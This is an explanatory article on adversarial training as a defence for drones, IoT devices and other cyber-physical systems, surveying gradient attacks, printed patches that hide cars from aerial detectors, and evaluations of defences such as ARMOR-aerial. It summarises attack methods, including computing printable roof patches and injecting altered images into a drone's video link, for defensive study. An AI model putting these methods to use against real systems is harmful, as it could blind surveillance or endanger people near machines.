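# Adversarial training as a defence for drones, IoT devices and other cyber-physical systems, and its limits

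## Adversarial training and the systems it is meant to protect

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Engineers alter ordinary training inputs slightly so that the model gets them wrong, then train it to give the correct answers. Researchers developed the method in image recognition after discovering in the early 2010s that a change too faint for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a photograph.

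The same families of model now help to fly drones, sort the traffic of devices on the Internet of Things (IoT, everyday objects with sensors and a network connection) and watch over power grids and water plants. These are all cyber-physical systems, in which software reads sensors and acts on the physical world. An attack on one can damage equipment or endanger people as well as put data at risk, and *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes such attacks from those on office computers for this reason. Adversarial training is an obvious candidate for protecting these systems, but it was designed with images in mind, and a running machine differs from an image in ways that affect the defence.

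### The loop and the models in it

A drone holds its height through a feedback loop. A sensor measures the height, a model or filter turns the raw measurement into an estimate, and a controller compares the estimate with the target and sets the motor speeds. The drone then rises or sinks. Because this physical process is part of the loop, each action the controller takes affects the sensor's next measurement.

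Learned models can be used at nearly every point of this loop. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, sorts them into perception (such as recognising objects in camera images), planning (choosing a path) and control, where neural networks increasingly supplement or replace hand-written rules. Each layer passes its output to the next with little human checking, so an error in perception can cause a wrong command to a motor.

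Other models monitor the control loop from outside it. An intrusion detection system (IDS) flags attacks in network traffic or sensor records. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a drone's IDS may run on board, but because the aircraft has little computing power, memory or battery to spare, it may instead run on nearby network equipment or at the ground control station. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tank of sulphuric acid, which can overflow with no alarm if an attacker alters the flow readings so that the detector finds nothing unusual. The attacker doesn't need to break into the model, because values altered at a sensor or in network packets reach it as ordinary input.

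Adversarial training can apply to either a controller or a detector. An attack that fools a controller immediately makes the machine move wrongly. Fooling a detector doesn't itself move the machine, but it lets another attack continue undetected.

### Adversarial examples

A model f takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values or meter readings, and predicts its label. If the correct label is y, an adversarial example is an altered input x′ that is close to x but for which f(x′) ≠ y. The definition of "close" is an assumption about the attacker. The alterations the attacker can make form the perturbation set, S, and the size of this set is the budget, ε. Most research on images lets every feature (each number in the input) change by at most ε in either direction, which is called an ℓ∞ bound. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget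 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness.

To find a harmful alteration, the attacker can borrow the machinery of training. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is on the input x. Training computes how L changes with θ and moves θ so as to lower it. The attacker computes how L changes with x, and moves x so as to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, which they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

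x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per feature, and the sign function keeps only each entry's sign. The attack then moves every feature by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, one of the networks tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied on a stronger attack that takes many small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

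xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the result to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. PGD recomputes the gradient at each new point, so it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on the same image, the final losses were almost equal. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients would rarely find a perturbation with a much higher loss.

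The gap between FGSM and PGD is just as clear on IoT data. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* (2025) includes an experiment on ToN-IoT, a public IoT dataset, with a classifier that scored 99.96% on unaltered records. FGSM with a budget of 0.15 reduced its accuracy to 29.9%, while PGD reduced it to 0.6% with a third of that budget. Testing a defence only against FGSM is therefore a weak test.

A linear model shows the arithmetic behind these attacks. Suppose it scores three features with the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and classifies an input as normal when the score is positive. The normal input (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) scores 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the model classifies it correctly. Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. The worst alteration lowers the first and third features and raises the second, whose weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 times the absolute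 value of the weight, for a total of 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. The score falls to −0.05, and the model no longer classifies the input as normal. For a linear model, FGSM finds exactly this alteration.

The drop equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of features. With 300 features of the same average weight, the same 0.1 per feature would move the score by 35. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was the main reason neural networks are vulnerable, because they behave too much like linear models. FGSM works on deep networks, but that explanation has not held up well for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more bending along the FGSM direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the linear account predicts.

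### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training in the form that later work has mostly kept, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the alteration δ in S that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. If S contains only the zero alteration, the formula reduces to ordinary training. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no alteration in S fools the model on that input, but this guarantee does not cover alterations outside S.

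One step of training goes like this. The program draws a batch of N inputs with their correct labels. It holds θ fixed and runs PGD on each input to obtain an alteration δᵢ. Then it computes the loss on the altered inputs, still against the original labels, and updates the parameters, which *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes as

θ ← θ − η · (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

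with η for the learning rate. The next batch meets the updated model, and PGD starts afresh. Since every PGD step needs a gradient computation of its own, the whole procedure costs several times as much as ordinary training.

The update treats δᵢ as a constant, although a different θ would have led to a different attack. Danskin's theorem, a classic optimisation result, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the true worst case still points in a direction that improves the worst case. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. Mądry and colleagues used the update anyway and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily.

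One training step of the linear model can be worked out by hand, using the logistic loss, a learning rate of 1 and no bias term. An ordinary step on the unaltered input changes the weights to (2.170, −0.745, 0.585). The score rises from 0.30 to 0.54, but the absolute weights still add up to 3.50, and the worst alteration still lowers the score by 0.35. An adversarial step uses the altered input (0.3, 0.7, 0.1) instead and changes the weights to (2.154, −0.641, 0.551). The score rises to 0.59, the absolute weights add up to 3.35, and the worst alteration now lowers the score by 0.335. The decision on this input would survive the attack after either step, but only the adversarial step has made the model less sensitive to alterations.

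Over a whole dataset, adversarial training pushes every correct score to exceed zero by more than ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This resembles weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights. However, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the adversarial penalty fades once the model classifies its inputs with plenty of margin, while weight decay continues to penalise large weights. If the model is too simple to fit the data, adversarial training makes the fit even worse.

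### What does and does not count

The term "adversarial training" covers two methods. Some projects compute adversarial examples once, from a finished model, add them to the dataset and retrain. Others recompute the examples at every training step against the current parameters. Retraining on a stored set changes which inputs fool the model, so the stored examples reflect its old weaknesses rather than its new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed their examples throughout training, and the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on examples computed from similar networks gives weaker protection. Mądry and colleagues note that PGD reliably defeats models trained this way once the attacker can compute gradients on the trained model itself.

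Fresh adversarial examples do not help much if the attack used to generate them is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to recognise the narrow pattern FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD.

Training with random noise is a much weaker defence than adversarial training. In the linear example, suppose each feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random. On average the score does not change, and only one of the eight sign patterns flips the decision. With 300 features, the worst pattern would almost never occur. In Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiment on digits, networks trained with two kinds of random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, about as many as a network with no such training.

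Another approach is to use a detector of adversarial examples, which tries to spot and reject suspicious inputs and leaves the model itself unchanged. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore lists detectors and input-cleaning methods as separate strands of defence. The terms can be confusing for an IDS, which is itself a detector of attacks. Adversarial training of an IDS means training it to recognise malicious traffic or readings that an attacker has disguised as normal.

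Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have little in common with adversarial training beyond the word "adversarial". In a GAN, a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to distinguish it from real data, with each training against the other. Engineers often use the output to enlarge a small dataset, for example with more samples of a rare attack. The basic scheme trains the generator to make realistic samples, not samples that a particular classifier gets wrong, and *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* accordingly treats GAN-based augmentation and adversarial training as two methods.

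### The price in ordinary accuracy

A model trained to classify altered inputs correctly draws different boundaries between classes and usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that a CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

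The numbers have since improved, but the trade-off remains. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 budget reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from differences in model design. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary models of the same or a closely related design on CIFAR-10 at that budget, and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These averages are somewhat rough because about half the matches use a related design, as nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.

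Several choices, including model size, shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training had worked on them. This is a problem for small devices. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, splits the loss into a clean part and a robust part with an adjustable weight between them, as *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) explains. If training continues past a certain point, robustness on new data declines while robustness on the training data keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that it gets worse with larger perturbation budgets. But with a small budget, protection can end abruptly. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of Mądry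 and colleagues' model dropped sharply just beyond the ε it had trained on.

Accuracy on normal inputs matters for a machine that runs all day. Nearly all the inputs a plant monitor receives are normal. If it checks one reading per second, each extra percentage point of error on normal readings means 864 more false alarms a day, and operators who get that many alarms will soon stop looking at them.

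### What the physical setting changes

An attacker can change any pixel in a digital image, but many alterations to a cyber-physical system's data are impossible because they would break the laws of physics or require access to wiring the attacker cannot reach. An alteration that respects these limits is called physically feasible. Wang and colleagues give two simple examples. A forged tank level must not exceed the tank's maximum, and a forged packet must keep its protocol type or it will no longer do its job. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) adds that, in power systems, the altered data should also leave the physical impact of the underlying attack largely intact, since an attacker gains nothing by evading detection if the attack does no harm.

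The perturbation budget usually used for images fits this setting badly. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) argues that an attacker is unlikely to nudge every sensor in an industrial plant by a tiny, perfectly coordinated amount. An attacker more plausibly controls a few sensors and can change their readings by a large amount. In the linear example, an attacker who controls only the first feature but can lower it by 0.5 reduces the score by 1.0, nearly three times the 0.35 reduction from the all-features attack. A model trained against a perturbation set copied from image research can therefore lose performance on unaltered data to resist changes that never happen, while remaining vulnerable to a large change in a single reading.

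*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) found that feasibility limits offer considerable resistance to attack methods that ignore them. However, the power-systems report describes modified methods that search within the limits and get past the grid's own data checks.

Readings are also linked across sensors and over time. *LogiC-Diff* (2026) treats the input as a window of several sensor channels over many time steps, and distinguishes alterations to one channel from coordinated alterations to all of them. The links help the defender, since a speed reading that disagrees with the change in position is suspect. They also let an attacker spread a large deviation over many small steps.

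Small errors can accumulate through feedback. If a drone's speed measurement is off by a constant 0.1 metres per second and nothing else corrects it, the drone is 6 metres out of place after a minute. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this effect in an attack that keeps each deviation small enough to avoid suspicion while the control loop adds them up. An accuracy figure for single inputs may not reveal such an attack at all, because it doesn't measure where the machine ends up.

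Finally, nobody has a full view of the system. Observability is the degree to which measurements reveal the system's true state, or the effect of an attack on it. Control theory often treats it as a yes-or-no property, but *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (2021) uses a graded version. If a state x is multiplied by a factor a at each step and a sensor reports c · x, the information in a series of readings about the starting state is proportional to c²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …). With c = 0.1, the readings contain a hundredth of the information they would with c = 1. The state is still observable in the yes-or-no sense, but an attacker who shifts one reading by 0.1 shifts the state inferred from it by 1, ten times as much as with c = 1. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) analyses a system of this kind with a = 0.9 and finds that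 the smaller c is, and so the poorer the sensor, the more everyday accuracy a filter designed for the worst case loses compared with a standard one.

In the extreme case, forged readings are identical to those that another possible state of the system would produce, as can happen in a power grid. Because the inputs are identical, a model must give the same answer in both cases, however it was trained.

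### What the attacker knows, and how to test a defence

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can alter. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters. A common method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real one. Wang and colleagues exclude white-box attacks from their survey of attacks on cyber-physical systems because they consider them less realistic there, and few intruders will indeed have a copy of a plant's detector.

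White-box tests are still worth running, because transfer tests can overstate a defence's robustness. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 7-step PGD examples from three sources. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 86.0% on examples computed on an ordinarily trained copy, 64.2% on examples from a separately trained robust copy, and 50.0% on examples computed on the network itself. The test with the ordinarily trained copy would, on its own, have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. A real attacker without the parameters may well produce stronger examples than that copy did, for instance by adversarially training the substitute too.

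Even an attacker who knows the model's parameters needs an attack suited to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. One reason to require such attacks is gradient masking. Some defences make the loss surface so jagged that its gradients no longer lead towards adversarial examples. PGD then finds none, although plenty exist, and the defence looks strong until someone tries a different search method.

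In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had already undergone some form of adaptive test. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but each had to be tuned to its target, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They also found that many defences that combine adversarial training with another method are less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

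Standard test suites catch some overstated claims of robustness. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews an earlier re-evaluation of more than fifty defended models with a fixed set of four attacks. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten points. *Auto-ART* also reviews a study that ran nine kinds of attack at varying strengths on sixteen models and scored each model by its worst result. By that measure, the models did worse than random guessing. Adversarial training against strong attacks has stood up better than most rivals for alterations like those in its perturbation set, and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* counts it among the most effective defences available. In IoT research, according to *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems*, the reported gains often hold only for particular datasets or attack scenarios.

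In a cyber-physical system, an adaptive attacker can also go around the hardened model. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes a self-driving car as a set of states (keeping its lane, slowing down, passing, parking), with different models at work in each. The attacker wants the car to stop, and knows the states but has only partial knowledge of the models. The attacker's best move while the car is keeping its lane depends on how easily the models used later, in slowing or parking, can be fooled, even if lane keeping doesn't use their sensors. Hardening the models used for slowing can therefore lead the attacker to target parking instead. The example uses a simplified car and assumed success probabilities, so it doesn't show how often this would work on a road. But testing only the hardened model would miss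 that route, and Choi and colleagues observe that most research on attacks against these systems still looks at one component at a time.

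## Drone cameras and printed patches

A drone that monitors traffic passes its video to an object detector, a model that draws a box around each car it finds. Vehicle counts, tracks and alerts all depend on those boxes. Someone who wants to hide a car usually can't access the video, so they can't make the faint pixel changes studied in image research. They can, however, print an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to fool a model, and stick it to the car's roof.

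### How a patch hides a car

Most of the aerial experiments use YOLOv3, a fast detector from 2018. It divides the image into grids of cells at three scales, and each cell predicts three boxes. Every box has an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, usually 0.5. To hide a car, a patch only has to push the score of the car's box below that threshold, without making the detector classify the car as something else.

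Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, computed such patches and tested them outdoors. They pasted a patch of random colours onto the cars in a set of photographs, then used the detector's gradients to change the patch's pixels until the highest objectness score in each image fell. The same patch had to work on all the photographs. It also had to survive printing and changing light, so they varied its size, angle and brightness during the computation. The printed roof patch was A0 size (1,189 by 841 millimetres). In one picture, the scores of two parked cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396.

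The perturbation set for a patch contains changes confined to a small area, which can use any colours a printer can produce. The usual perturbation set for images allows every pixel to change by up to 8/255. A patch can change the pixels it covers by about thirty times that limit.

Training on small changes to every pixel prepares a model poorly for printed patches. Two linear models with ten features each show why. One gives every feature a weight of 0.1, and the other gives one feature a weight of 1 and the rest 0. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 can lower either model's score by 0.1, so adversarial training with that budget does not favour either model. If the attacker can instead shift only one feature, but by 1.0, the evenly weighted model loses 0.1, while the model that relies on one feature can lose 1.0.

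Experiments on image classifiers support this. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports that ordinary adversarial training did poorly on faces and traffic signs once a patch covered a tenth of the image or more. Classifiers trained on images with an adversarial rectangle performed well even when the patch covered a fifth. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, also searched for the most harmful position for the rectangle. Their training made classifiers much more robust to patches and, unlike training against faint changes, did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

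Adversarial training can therefore work against patches if the perturbation set fits the attack, but the evidence for detectors is less encouraging. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between computing a patch to attack YOLOv10, a newer model of the same family, and hardening the detector by adversarial training. Patches from later rounds generalised better than earlier ones, and adversarial training alone did not protect the detector well enough.

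### On the roof or around the car

A patch can also lie on the ground. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a roof patch with three strips laid around the car and with two strips along its sides. They pasted each pattern digitally into photographs of a side street and measured how much the detector's confidence fell. Without patches, the detector's mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well it ranks real cars above false detections over all thresholds, was 56.2%.

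| Placement | Confidence lost, computed pattern | Confidence lost, random pattern | mAP, computed pattern | mAP, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Two strips at the sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

The three strips reduced the detector's confidence the most, but the roof patch reduced mAP slightly more. Woo and Lee attribute most of the harm to the computed pattern, and the confidence figures support this. The mAP figures do not. A roof patch of random colours lowered mAP by 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed one, because the detector had not learned to handle rectangles on roofs, adversarial or not.

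Outdoors, roof patches worked better than strips on the ground. The tests measured the share of the detector's usual confidence in a car that remained once the patch was in place. On a side street filmed from 40 metres up, that share was between 0.20 and 0.34 with roof patches. With ground strips, it was 0.43 for a grey car and 0.75 for a white one. A roof patch moves with the car, but Woo and Lee suggest that the strips rely on exact spacing between car and pattern, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt.

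Woo and Lee credit these outdoor figures to Du and colleagues, and their table repeats the 2021 values exactly, so the two papers provide only one set of outdoor measurements. It covers three cars at two sites. In a car park filmed by a drone at 60 metres, roof patches reduced the detector's confidence to 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 of its normal value, depending on the car and the light. At 0.75, a car that normally scores 0.9 still scores about 0.67, which is enough for detection. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that patches were far harder to make work in desert tests, and warns that the real-world threat may be overstated.

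### Training with a few hundred labelled images

Woo and Lee recommend that adversarial training for aerial detectors include realistic patch placements, though they tested no defence themselves. One obstacle is a shortage of labelled images. A drone can film for hours, but someone has to draw boxes around the objects by hand, and altitude, camera angle and light vary between sites. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) set out to harden a detector using fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the site. CIFAR-10, by comparison, has 60,000. Their method is called ARMOR-aerial here because an unrelated drone controller is also named ARMOR.

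Scarce data makes robust overfitting a particular worry. YOLOv3 has more than 60 million parameters, enough to fit the adversarial versions of a few hundred photographs without becoming harder to fool on new ones. Wang, Lau and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the loss of clean performance that tends to accompany robustness, so by reducing it they mean keeping clean performance high. They don't report whether the gap between robustness on training images and on test images widened during training.

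ARMOR-aerial adapts on-manifold adversarial training. The manifold hypothesis holds that realistic images, a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Adding faint speckle to a photograph usually moves it off this surface, to an image no camera would record, while repainting a car in the scene moves it along the surface. On-manifold adversarial training searches for changes along the surface that cause the model to make mistakes, and trains on the resulting images. On toy problems it has improved both robustness and clean accuracy. But it normally needs a generative model to represent the surface, and training one takes about 10,000 images even when starting from a pre-trained model.

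Wang, Lau and colleagues regard a printed patch on a car as close to an on-manifold attack, and replace both computationally intensive steps with ones that need little computation. They black out everything outside the labelled boxes, so that only the cars remain, instead of training a generative model. To avoid computing adversarial patches, they place rectangles of random pixels in the middle of the boxes and draw new ones on every pass through the data. Both steps use boxes that ordinary training already needs.

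Training starts from a YOLOv3 detector that has already learned to find cars in a public collection of overhead photographs. For the main experiment, the new data are 780 images from the side street that Du and colleagues filmed, each copied ten times with simulated weather. Random patches appear on the cars throughout. Training then has three phases:

1. Ordinary fine-tuning on full photographs adapts the detector to the street.
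2. Fine-tuning on the blacked-out images makes it rely on the cars themselves. It can also teach the model a shortcut, that anything not black is a car, which produces false detections all over a normal photograph.
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of blacked-out and full photographs removes the shortcut, because the model now sees plenty of background that has no box around it.

In use, the detector receives ordinary video. The defence adds no computation after training, which matters on a drone with little processing power.

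### What ARMOR-aerial improved

The main test uses 63 other images of the same street. The attacker computes one patch on the original detector, without knowing about any defence (the transfer patch), and another with access to the defended model (the defence-aware patch). The figures are objectness scores averaged over all cars.

| Defence | No patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch | Printed transfer patch |
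|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.14–0.30 | not tested |
| PAD | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.14–0.30 | not tested |
| PAD with SAM | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.14–0.30 | not tested |
| SHIELD | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.14–0.30 | not tested |
| ARMOR-aerial | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Randomised smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. PAD masks regions whose information content and compressibility stand out, and SAM, a general image-segmentation model, can refine the mask's outline. SHIELD compresses the image as a JPEG to remove fine patterns, which does little against patches designed to be smooth. All of these defences build on the fine-tuned detector. The defence-aware patch used to test them targets only that detector and doesn't account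 for the smoothing, masking or compression. A patch tailored to each defence could well have lowered their scores further, so this choice doesn't inflate ARMOR-aerial's lead.

The choice of confidence as the main measure matters. Wang, Lau and colleagues also report average precision, the single-class version of mAP, and on that measure the two defences are close. Under the defence-aware patch, average precision was 0.97 for ARMOR-aerial and 0.95 for plain fine-tuning with simulated weather. Under the transfer patch, it was 1.00 and 0.99. The fine-tuned detector gave patched cars very low confidence scores, but it gave nearly everything else in the picture even lower ones. On this street, an operator could have recovered most of the cars by lowering the detection threshold. A threshold that low might cause false alarms elsewhere, and the researchers don't test this option.

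Adaptive attacks narrowed the lead as well. Wang, Lau and colleagues varied the defence-aware attack in five ways, one at a time. Aiming at the average score instead of the highest reduced ARMOR-aerial's confidence from 0.62 to 0.52. Starting from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch reduced it to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. They don't report an attack that combines the successful changes, and they didn't print a defence-aware patch, so the outdoor score of 0.75 applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

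ARMOR-aerial carried over to other conditions. For a moving drone above a crowded car park, with only 541 images, it scored 0.73 under the transfer patch and 0.71 under the defence-aware patch, compared with 0.55 and 0.43 for the fine-tuned detector. It scored 0.78 against strips around the car, which its training never included. The strips were tested only as a transfer attack, because making defence-aware strips would have taken over 600 times as much computation as making a roof patch.

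Motion blur was a harder test. Driving fast in a small area is dangerous, so the experimenters filmed palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors. Adding a printed patch lowered ARMOR-aerial's score from 0.65 to 0.59 and the fine-tuned detector's from 0.95 to 0.23. Wang, Lau and colleagues suspect that a detector forced to concentrate on a car's appearance is affected more when blur changes it.

### Whether random patches can replace adversarial ones

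Training with random patches helps, even though random noise gave almost no protection in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments. One likely reason is that a random patch covers whatever was on the roof, so the detector learns to rely on the bonnet, the windows and the outline of the car instead. An attacker who controls the roof then has less influence on the score. Random patches also accustom the detector to seeing a rectangle on the roof, and Woo and Lee's random patterns show how much harm an unfamiliar rectangle can do by itself.

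By adding the components one after another, Wang, Lau and colleagues obtained these scores under the defence-aware patch:

| Training | No patch | Defence-aware patch | Average precision, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated weather only | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| With random patches and the blacked-out phase | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| All three phases | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

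Random patches alone left the average far below the threshold. Most of the gain came when backgrounds were also blacked out. The effect of blacking out backgrounds without random patches is unknown, because every version trained on blacked-out images also had random patches.

The paper doesn't test the claim directly, which would mean keeping the masking and replacing the random patches with adversarial ones recomputed during training. Wang, Lau and colleagues tried fine-tuning with two published adversarial training methods, one designed for object detectors and one for transferring robustness to a new task with little data. They describe both as highly unstable, with bad results in every setting, but leave out the figures. They also don't say whether the adversarial examples were patches or faint changes to the whole image. Training on faint changes would have been wrong for this attack.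 They did not compare ARMOR-aerial with on-manifold adversarial training, which they consider unsuited to scarce data, or with RobustDet, an adversarially trained detector that must be trained from scratch on a large dataset.

They offer a geometric analysis as further support. If the method keeps the detector's internal features close to a simple surface, those features should vary in fewer independent ways. The estimated number of dimensions was 1.64 for ARMOR-aerial and 1.74 for the undefended detector, with a spread of more than 0.5 around each value. The difference is small compared with the spread, and ordinary fine-tuning might explain it equally well, because the undefended detector had never trained on images of the street.

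ARMOR-aerial needs few resources and raised confidence well above that of five alternatives, none of them adversarially trained. Random patches may be a better choice than adversarial training when labels are scarce, since adversarial training is hard to stabilise on so little data, but these experiments don't show that they are.

### Networks that steer from a camera image

Some drones use a camera to steer. DroNet, a small neural network for this purpose, takes one image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. It is still in use, and *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) describes a version that runs on a palm-sized drone.

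An attack on a label either succeeds or fails, because the label changes or it doesn't. A steering angle has no such boundary, and almost any alteration to the image will move it a little. The experimenter therefore has to decide how large a change counts as a success. For a network F and a chosen threshold τ, the attack succeeds if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≥ τ

The result depends heavily on τ. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) point out in *Flying Adversarial Patches* that the formula also compares the new output with the old one instead of the correct one, so a "successful" attack may even improve the steering. For DroNet, the formula combines the steering and collision outputs, so a change of 0.5 could be a swerve, a false collision warning or some of each.

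Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, attacked DroNet. Marcello (2025) describes the method and results in lecture slides of the same title. The attacker knows the model and inserts altered images into the drone's Wi-Fi link. For each image, the attack searches for the smallest alteration that changes the output by at least τ. As a defence, Tian and colleagues computed adversarial examples once, from the trained model, and retrained DroNet on them. The attack's success rate fell from 98.45% to 92.15% with τ = 0.5, and from 89.15% to 81.32% with τ = 1.0. Training took 16.5 hours instead of 4.1.

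Such a small gain is unsurprising for a stored set of examples, because the set reflects the old model's weaknesses. The success rate may also understate the benefit, since the attack can keep enlarging the alteration, with no fixed limit, until the output moves far enough. A more robust model might force larger and more visible changes, but the slides give the size of the alterations only for the undefended model. In the same tests, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate at τ = 0.25 from 99.93% to 97.61%, while defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first one's outputs and internal features, reduced it to 61.24% at its best setting.

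Two years earlier, a study of car-driving networks found similar results. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, tested five attacks on three networks that predict a steering value between −1 and 1 from road images. They counted a deviation above 0.3 as a success. IT-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign method over five steps, Opt uses optimisation to find a small alteration to each image, and AdvGAN trains a generator network to produce the alterations. The other two attacks are universal versions of Opt and AdvGAN, which apply one alteration to every image. Deng and colleagues retrained each network five times, each time adding examples from a different attack. The table gives success rates before retraining and the range afterwards.

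| Attack | Epoch network | Nvidia network | VGG16 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2% → 39.3–53.2% | 31.8% → 11.2–16.0% | 16.2% → 3.1–7.3% |
| Opt | 91.2% → 90.3–96.8% | 99.3% → 90.3–99.6% | 95.8% → 96.8–100% |
| Opt, universal | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 99.9–100% |
| AdvGAN | 99.5% → 99.8–100% | 99.5% → 99.7–99.8% | 98.0% → 98.3–99.8% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 99.8% → 99.1–99.6% | 96.4% → 89.5–96.3% | 96.3% → 91.8–99.2% |

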